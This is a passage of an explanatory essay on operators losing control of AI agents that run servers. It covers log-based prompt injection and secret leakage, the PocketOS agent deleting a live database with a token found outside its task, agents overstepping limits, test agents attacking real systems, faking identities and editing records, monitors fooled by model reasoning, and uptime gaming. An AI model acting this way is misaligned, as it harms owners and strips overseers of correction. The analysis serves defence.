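Operators could lose practice much sooner than they lose their jobs. In SREGym, between 60% and 72% of the agents' tool calls were commands that only read the system's state, and agents typically ran 19 to 28 of these before they changed anything. If people work similarly, most of the steps in handling an incident are reading, which a read-only agent can already take over. An operator who receives a finished explanation and types in the repair still has write access but misses most of the practice. This supports people who want to act early, because the loss of skill they fear can begin before agents get write access.

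### What can go wrong when an agent only reads

A read-only agent may often give a wrong explanation. Even the best agent in SREGym misdiagnosed 27% of the faults, and 37% when there were disturbances. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was pursuing. An operator at the shop could then spend the night repairing something that was never broken, or do damage by following the advice.

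Checking the explanation would prevent this, but only if the operator makes the effort. At Meta, people relied on an AI system's advice, which contributed to a breach reported in March 2026.

An outsider can also mislead the agent deliberately. Logs often contain text that strangers supplied, such as the name someone typed into a login form. Suppose an attacker enters a "name" that reads like a note from the database team, saying that the transaction logs are safe to delete. The shop's agent may repeat this as a finding, and the operator never sees where the advice came from. Li and colleagues regard such planted instructions as an old kind of attack, in which untrusted input controls what a program does next.

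Restricting an agent to reading can make it easier to deceive. Li and colleagues gave agents a note with a false date in two tasks, one about renewing a security certificate and the other about a period when changes were forbidden. The false note had no effect in any of 30 runs, because the agents could run a command to check the computer's clock. When a tool returned a false time, the agents believed it in all 15 runs. An agent that cannot run commands has no second source to check. A company may have good reasons to remove that ability, but it should then give the agent another trustworthy way to check important facts. This need not include permission to change the server.

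An agent that keeps notes could carry a planted claim from one investigation into the next. The three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested wrote text to their memory files and loaded it as instructions in later sessions. Amazon's agent has kept memories of past investigations since June 2026. Li and colleagues did not test it, and it may handle memories more safely, but any agent that learns from what it reads could have this problem.

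Finally, some of the information an agent can read gives access to other systems. Li and colleagues asked agents to read a secret, such as a key for another service, that a program on the same machine was using. Codex printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI hid it each time. Microsoft advises engineers to restrict even read access to secrets. Since August, AWS has let customers give its agent permission to decrypt data. If a read-only agent at the shop included an administrator's key in its report, anyone who saw the report could use that key to change the server.

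## Whether agents stay within the authority they are given

An owner usually means to give an agent less authority than its credential allows. Agents exceed the intended authority in three ways. In a *mistake*, the agent gets the facts or its instructions wrong and does something the owner would have forbidden. In *manipulation*, an outsider or an insider steers the agent into doing something forbidden. In *overreach*, the agent pursues its task past a known limit. A limit counts as known if the agent's instructions or the evidence available to it made the limit clear, regardless of what happened inside the model.

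Whether a loss of control lasts depends on what happens after people notice it. If the agent made a mistake, operators can usually recover by restoring a backup and narrowing the agent's credential, because nothing is working against them. If someone manipulated the agent, operators face a human opponent, but revoking the agent's credential usually shuts that person out too. If the agent overreached, it might treat the correction as another obstacle to its task. Overreach is therefore the best evidence for the fear of lasting loss of control. Mistakes and manipulation mostly show poor access management, unless operators have already lost the means to recover. Real cases often combine mistakes, manipulation and overreach.

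### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a popular AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

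The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

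The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

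On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the deleted data had been recovered, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but its article doesn't mention Railway's recovery and probably describes the situation before it.

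Crane and Railway also disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, and that PocketOS had used the broadest type. He admits that Railway's design made the broad token the easiest to create. Both men may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes, apart from a login scheme for outside apps, limit where a token works, and none limits it to one job such as managing domains.

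Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups on the volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could already undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. The company had reason to know about the gap earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that deletions requested this way were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. PocketOS got its data back, but the employee's reply suggests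 that customers could not count on recovery.

### What the "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action and published the answer as a confession. In it, the agent lists its safety rules, admits to breaking all of them, and gives as its reason a guess that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

A language model produces an answer like this, like any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. The conversation already contained the deletion and a question about why it had happened, and the model had its rules to quote from, so an admission of guilt was likely whatever had led to the deletion. Anthropic found a similar problem when it questioned a later model, Claude Mythos 5, about harm it might have done. The model's answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would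 see what it wrote.

PocketOS could check parts of the confession against its logs, which should show whether the agent looked up which environments used the volume before deleting it. The logs can't show that the agent guessed, or that it understood the rules and chose to ignore them.

Whether the agent broke its rules is less clear than its confession suggests. The longest rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which act on the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted a storage volume, which isn't a git command, so it didn't break the wording of that rule. But nobody had asked for the deletion, and a careful engineer would have seen that the rule's purpose covered it.

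Some commentators have taken the confession at face value. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, calls it revealing because the agent "articulated that it guessed". The token and the deletion request are enough to support his conclusion that this was a failure of access control, even without the confession.

### An overreaching agent or missing safeguards

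People who blame the agent can point out that it searched for a credential nobody had given it for the task. Giving the agent its own narrow credential would not have prevented that, because it could take any key it found as long as it could read the developer's files.

A legal commentary on Mondaq blames people instead. It lists four failures: a token with too many rights, no confirmation before the deletion, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible steps. On this reading, the agent behaved like a contractor who takes a foolish shortcut, and the remedies have existed for decades. The commentary wrongly describes the deletion request as unauthenticated. Railway's server carried out the request because it came with a valid token, so a stricter login check would not have helped.

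Both readings are right about the cause, because changing either the agent or the safeguards could have saved the database, but they lead to different expectations about future incidents. If missing safeguards were the whole problem, Railway has fixed much of it with a 48-hour delay, and other providers can do the same. If agents tend to look for ways around obstacles, each repair blocks one of those ways, and a more capable agent may find others. The PocketOS incident can't settle which expectation is right, because nobody has counted how often agents met a bad credential and stopped to ask.

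The case was a deviation by Stix and colleagues' definitions. It hurt a small company and its customers, but people contained it within days, without resistance. It also offers a little evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that market forces will keep people in control. Railway added the delay within a week, and Crane kept praising the service. But Railway still encourages customers to connect agents. It steers customers towards its own tools, which use short-lived tokens, and its own agent holds destructive changes for a person to review.

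Crane also describes an earlier failure relevant to people who want limits set while agents can only read. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep an agent read-only until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, after an agent had deleted files and terminated running programs despite instructions to halt, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. If an agent's credential allows changes, the agent stays read-only only while the product enforces that limit correctly.

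### Helpful to the wrong person

In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a patching agent deletes firewall logs because an insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to. This is a simple case of manipulation, and it works because the system checks the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking. The agent has made no factual error, and nobody has given it a rule against deleting logs. A conventional patching program could not be manipulated this way, because it cannot take requests in plain English.

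Firewall logs record which computers connected to which. Deleting them breaks nothing immediately, but an operator who later discovers an intrusion can't tell how far it went. Manipulation can therefore prolong a loss of control by destroying records that people need to regain it.

In another, longer-lasting hypothetical case from the agencies, a company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to handle purchasing, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The payments go out under a trusted identity, so the logs look normal and nobody raises an alarm.

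The company has lost control of its spending, perhaps for months, but to an ordinary criminal. Narrower permissions and a second review of them would have limited the damage.

### A target that is too easy to hit

The agencies' uptime agent turns off security updates to avoid restarts, without any attacker being involved. This is an example of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The goal here is measured by the share of time a server is running.

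Suppose updates take the shop's server down for ten minutes a month, so it is up 99.98% of the time. An agent judged only on uptime can raise that to 100% by blocking the updates, but the server then accumulates flaws that attackers know about.

Whether this is a mistake or overreach depends on what other information the agent had. If nobody mentioned updates, the person who wrote the goal made the mistake, but if the instructions also required monthly updates, the agent overreached.

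This invented case is more worrying than PocketOS in that the problem is harder to notice. Crane noticed the deletion almost at once and reported it to Railway within ten minutes. In this case, an owner who watches the uptime figure sees it improve, and may therefore give the agent wider rights. By the time somebody exploits a flaw that one of the missing updates would have fixed, the agent may be running more servers in the same way.

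### When a limit drops out of the summary

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep their authority when the task is legitimate and nobody is attacking them. The researchers, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, suspected that part of the cause was how agents handle long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the program around it replaces the earlier history with a summary. The summary naturally covers what the agent has done and still has to do, but it can easily leave out what the agent must not do.

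The researchers tested this in simulated jobs. In one, a new software version had failed, and the agent had to prepare a plan for returning to the old one. Its instructions were not to carry out the plan and, if a preliminary check failed, to wait for the person in charge of the release. The check always failed. The researchers varied whether the job was urgent, whether the summary left out the limits, and whether the agent had a working tool for the forbidden action. The agent always had a permitted way to finish. They counted only unauthorised actions that changed something in the simulated system.

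Five models did six kinds of job across 1,200 runs. Each cell of the table shows the share of 300 runs in which the agent exceeded its authority.

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in view | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

Comparing 9.3% with 55% is fairer than comparing 0% with 55%, because the 0% rate comes from cases where the forbidden action wasn't available. Urgency had a smaller effect. When the limits were missing and the action was available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models overstepped slightly less often under pressure.

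The researchers then ran ten new kinds of urgent job, with the limits missing and the forbidden action available. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 20% in a job about granting access rights to 100% in the software job, and from 30% to 92% across models. When the researchers repeated the 250 runs with the limits in view, no agent overstepped.

The harm came from leaving the limits out of the summaries, rather than from summarizing itself. In four of the jobs where agents overstepped most often, they did so in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none of 100 runs when it kept them.

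Most of these oversteps were mistakes in the sense used here, because the agent could no longer see the limit, although Ying and colleagues call them all a loss of control. In the software job, the summary mentioned the goal, the failed check and the option of returning directly to the old version. A human engineer who took over with only that note might have gone ahead too. Some models were more cautious than others. Given a similarly bare summary about abusive accounts, one asked for approval before suspending them, while another suspended five without asking.

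Only the 28 runs (9.3%) were overreach, because in those the agent still had its limits in view. They also give reason to doubt that keeping limits in view is enough, even though it worked every time in the ten new jobs.

The study doesn't measure how often this happens in real work, because the researchers removed the limits on purpose. If real summaries lost an important limit in 1% of long jobs, and the forbidden action were always available, the 62% rate would mean that agents overstep in about 0.6% of long jobs. For a retailer whose agents do 1,000 such jobs a week, that is about six cases a week. The problem would nearly disappear if summaries almost never lost limits, and it would disappear if the server refused the forbidden action regardless of what the agent remembered.

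Lost limits probably don't explain PocketOS, because the agent could still quote its rules afterwards.

### Tests that reached real systems

In other tests in 2026, agents acted against people and companies that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic found four such incidents across seven test runs. In each, a Claude model was working on a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving a hidden piece of data. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

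The incidents differed in kind. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its behaviour was closer to a mistake, though a reckless one. An unreleased research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it worked out that they were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

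Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described this as a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted drawing strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from its written reasoning. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

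The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

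Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents in its four incidents, but AISI's incident had some of both. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

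It is debatable whether these agents broke known limits, because Anthropic's instructions did not define which systems were part of the exercise and AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. The best evidence of overreach comes from experiments that AISI ran afterwards in simulated copies of its test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

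These incidents don't show agents resisting being stopped. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and none of the agents had attacked its own systems. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise. But unlike an exercise, an operational role such as keeping the shop's database running has no end. An agent that pushed past limits to do such a task would have a reason to keep doing so, and withdrawing its credential would interfere with the task. Overreach could therefore become lasting, though this is so far an inference from shorter tasks.

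Automated checks might miss the same problems as the agents they supervise. Anthropic ran several of its checks on the records of the incidents. The check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and newer monitors that can interrupt an agent caught this behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

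### From staged tasks to real work

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Both organisations have an interest in reassuring people, but they also have good reasons for their assessments. The exercises rewarded agents for breaking into systems. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nearly impossible tasks may push models towards forbidden solutions. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all they needed, so faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour.

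The attacks agents make in tests seem less likely to carry over to real work than their habit of looking for a way around a block. An operations agent has no reason to attack a stranger's software project, but it does get blocked when its credential expires, a server refuses a command, or a repair needs a permission it doesn't have. The PocketOS agent was blocked in this way and, although its instructions didn't involve a cyberattack, it found a key and used it.

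Staged tasks are better at showing that a kind of failure exists, and which conditions make it more common, than at estimating how often an owner will encounter it. The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) came from one very hard exercise with the normal protections off, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar rate on the shop's server. A few hundred staged runs also cannot rule out a failure that occurs rarely in millions of real ones.

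### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

Newer models overstep their authority less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

A larger test shows a steeper fall. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and in most of them the only way to finish the task was to get out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

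| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A model usually had to leave its task unfinished to score this well. This test is more relevant to operators than the hacking exercises are, because using a key from outside the sandbox is close to what the PocketOS agent did.

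The figures cover what models used, and models reach outside more often than that. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that places something useful to the model outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though once there they misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, enough to lower a rate of 25% to 1%. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that agents mostly keep to limits they can see.

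However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. For example, a hypothetical model might suspect a test in 90% of scenarios and never overstep in those, but overstep in 31% of the rest. Its average would be 3.1%, but its rate on a real server, where nothing made it suspicious, would be 31%. If suspicion did not affect its behaviour, the rate would be 3.1% in both settings, so the published average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

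A model that suspects it is being tested might also behave worse than it would on a real server, because nothing seems to be at stake. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better in the copies of AISI's test because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The sandbox figures somewhat support the training explanation. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but scored almost the same, so the extra suspicion probably doesn't explain much of the difference from Mythos 5. However, Opus 5.5 may still have been suspicious often enough to affect its score.

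Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The Mythos 5 incident strongly supports this advice because the model also described real systems as a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may be behaving well only for the test.

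An owner can collect better evidence without staging a test. If the shop's server refuses requests outside the agent's authority and records each refusal, the owner can count how often the agent tries to overstep in real work, without risking the database. The count would miss any attempt made with somebody else's key, as happened at PocketOS, unless the shop keeps such keys out of the agent's reach.

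## Whether people can take the work back

An agent that oversteps its authority causes a lasting loss of control only if people can't resume its work. Suppose the shop's agent has looked after the order database for two years, and one night it starts deleting the wrong files. To run the database by hand again, the shop needs four things:

- *The right to stop the agent*: somebody who is awake can revoke its credential without having to find the owner first.
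- *Knowledge of the current state*: the operator knows what the agent has changed, what it was halfway through, and which of its earlier repairs the server now relies on.
- *Practised skill*: the operator can find a fault and repair it today, as opposed to having done so two years ago.
- *Enough staff*: one person may be able to restore the database, but can't also do everything else the agent did, night after night.

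An owner can send one email to give an operator the right to revoke a credential. Working out the state of an unfamiliar server may take hours or days, and hiring and training people takes months. A company that tests only its stop switch doesn't test whether it has the knowledge and staff to take the work back, which take longer to restore.

Stop switches can fail too. China Airlines Flight 140 crashed in 1994 after its pilots tried to land while the autopilot, set to abandon the landing, overrode their controls. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot so that manual control always took precedence. A stop can also come too late. In its *Computer Security* column, the security office at CERN, the physics laboratory, tells staff to be ready to kill an agent's action immediately, and adds that they might only be able to contain the damage.

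### The ironies of automation

The classic account of how operators lose knowledge and skill is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people, so the operator gets the rare, hard cases. But the machine now does the ordinary work that used to keep the operator in practice. When the operator has to take over, something is usually wrong already, and fixing it requires someone better than average.

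Bainbridge distinguished the skill of running a plant from knowledge of its current state. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need time to learn its present state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who has to take over suddenly has much less information to act on.

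Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If the shop's agent clears the disk every night, people may not notice that something is filling it faster each week until the agent can't keep up.

Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same is probably true of servers now. If a retailer's operators take over smoothly from agents in 2026, that is weak evidence that its operators could do so in 2036, when many of them may have learned the job alongside agents.

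She also concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. If the shop's agent fails 25 times a year, the operator gets a real repair to do about once every two weeks. If a better agent fails only twice a year, the shop has to set up practice repairs for the operator.

Her paper is an argument built on earlier studies and examples, so it can't settle how much skill people lose, or how quickly.

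### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, but the group's ability to handle the aircraft was mostly intact.

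The pilots did worse at the thinking that flying requires. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the descent, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles at the point where they had to abandon the landing. The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had a working one. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

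An operator's work is more like a pilot's navigation and diagnosis than a pilot's handling of the controls. An operator can look up a command, but knowing which of forty strange log entries matters takes practice. If operators' skills fade as pilots' do, they will lose the ability to find faults before the ability to repair them.

The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues describe an experiment from 1971 that had a baseline. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an operator who uses an agent still sees the server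 every day.

Watching may help if the operator pays attention. In the simulation, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. Another possible explanation is that weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

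### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors then had the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

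They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Patients in the second period were somewhat younger and more often male, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Something else may still have changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season and the mix of patients among the possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

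A Norwegian trial that took the software away again found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such software. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

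| | Before | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first period and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest loss among them.

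Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who still had the software on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues measured them after it was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would help a company that plans to withdraw an agent over several months, but not the shop's operator at three in the morning, who, like the Polish doctors, is used to having help and is suddenly without it.

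The work in neither study is much like an operational role. The software only pointed things out, and the doctors still held the instrument and did the rest of the work. An agent acting alone takes over much more of the work, and for longer than three months.

### Learning the job with AI

Junior operators may never learn the skills that senior operators risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts. People need similar skills to supervise an agent. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. One of the researchers works for Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want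 this result.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who asked about concepts, or made sure they understood the code they got, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while those who left the writing or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%. But participants chose their own approach, and more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

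A later experiment with 55 students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), had a similar result. Students with AI got 89% on the programming task, against 69% for the others, but they remembered less of it, scoring 41% against 53% on a quiz straight afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. The gap barely changed in those two days, so the students with AI had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

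Other results are more favourable to AI. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of 1,069 people learning to program and found that AI had no significant effect on exam results. Three of the ten studies let learners use AI in the exam, which strongly affected the results, so the average is a poor measure of what people can do alone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. AI helped them a great deal while they practised, but made no detectable difference when they worked without it straight afterwards.

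In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reports a supervised trial in which people who had used an assistant did better on a later test without it, especially if they had asked it to explain things. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Companies collect plenty of data on what people produce with AI but almost none on what those people can do without it.

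For the retailer, this means a junior operator's output is poor evidence of skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes the same point about 10,419 competitive programmers, some of whom used AI to support their practice and others to replace it. The two groups' work with AI could look identical, but supervised contests that banned AI appeared to distinguish them. An exercise without the agent could do the same for operators.

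All of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, and most involved chat assistants. None followed experienced operators whose servers an agent had been running for a year. The results make it plausible that operators will lose the skill to take over, particularly if they leave the diagnosis to the agent, but don't show how soon that would happen.

### Believing the machine and keeping up with it

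An operator with the necessary skill may still not step in when an automated system is wrong, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on the system's output. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, lists automation bias among the ways people can lose effective control while keeping formal authority. Another is the "speed-oversight gap", in which a system acts faster than people can check and approve what it does.

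Suppose an agent applies a faulty setting to 1,000 servers, one per second, and finishes in under 17 minutes. An alarm sounds after one minute. The operator needs another five minutes to wake up and log in, then fifteen more to understand the problem. If the operator waits to understand it before stopping the agent, all 1,000 servers will have the faulty setting. If the operator stops the agent on logging in, 360 will have it. If the company had limited the agent to ten servers an hour, one or two would have it by then.

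The limit helps far more than a quicker operator could, but it also removes some of the speed the company was paying for. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the start of a failure until somebody contains it. That includes the time to check the alarm and get a decision approved, since a detector that responds in a second is little use if approval takes an hour.

Their review is better at organising the subject than at showing how often control fails. They treat automation bias as well established, since it was known long before language models. They also argue that language models make it worse because the models' answers are persuasive, which is reasonable but not measured. They invented the example of an electricity company where an attacker corrupts a reference document and a tired operator accepts the resulting advice. They acknowledge that evidence of AI failures spreading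 between systems is sparse.

The literature is also lopsided. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept, 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders and only 40 with who keeps control, though a source could count under several headings. They warn that these numbers reflect what people have written about, not how often anything happens.

Bainbridge had already described in 1983 the speed gap that they call qualitatively new. She wrote that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. The range of things the machine might do has changed since then. Operators know roughly what a bad result from a valve controller would look like, but they may not know this for an agent with administrator rights.

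Telling operators to be more sceptical of automation would not solve this. In the altimeter test, most pilots ignored the automatic guidance and trusted the faulty instrument. They needed the habit of checking a second source.

### Drills, manual modes and rollback

Aviation is also the best evidence that people can automate most of a job and keep authority over it. Pilots who go six months without flying lose the right to fly by instruments. Many airlines let crews switch off the automation to practise, and standard procedure requires them to check the navigation computer's work, for example by roughly calculating for themselves when to descend. The simulator tests showed that these practices didn't keep every skill fresh, but pilots still fly the aircraft when the automation can't.

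Cloud companies have their own versions, such as Google's staged changes and its Red Button. These work the same way whether a script or a language model makes the changes.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. At the shop, two operators could spend four hours a month working together without the agent to find a fault that a colleague has planted in a copy of the server. Their combined time would be 96 hours a year, about 5% of one full-time job.

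People have to practise with varied faults. The pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the simulator than those who hadn't. Casner and colleagues think this may be because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A company that practises restoring the same backup every quarter could have the same problem.

The larger difference is that regulators make pilots stay in practice, while an ordinary shop can cancel its exercises.

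### When agents also write the code and the instructions

A pilot's knowledge of the Boeing 747-400 stays accurate because the aircraft changes little from year to year. If a retailer's agents make thousands of changes a week, its system is different every month, and human operators' knowledge of it goes out of date. The agents may also have written the software and the *runbooks*, the instructions for dealing with known faults.

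Agents might keep runbooks more accurate than people do, because they can update them after every change without getting bored. But an agent that misunderstood how the database works could put the same mistake in the software, the runbook and the test that is supposed to catch it. An operator who followed the runbook exactly would then repeat the mistake. People can find such mistakes by rebuilding a copy of the server from the runbook alone, with the agent switched off.

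That exercise tests whether the instructions work, not whether the operator understands the server. Bainbridge pointed out that no set of procedures covers every fault, so companies expect operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

Rollback is less affected by this change, because an operator can restore yesterday's version no matter who wrote it. But it doesn't undo everything. Suppose the agent changes the way the shop stores its orders on Monday, and the operator finds a serious fault on Friday. If the operator restores the old software, it can't read the four days of orders stored in the new format. Someone has to convert them, which requires understanding both versions.

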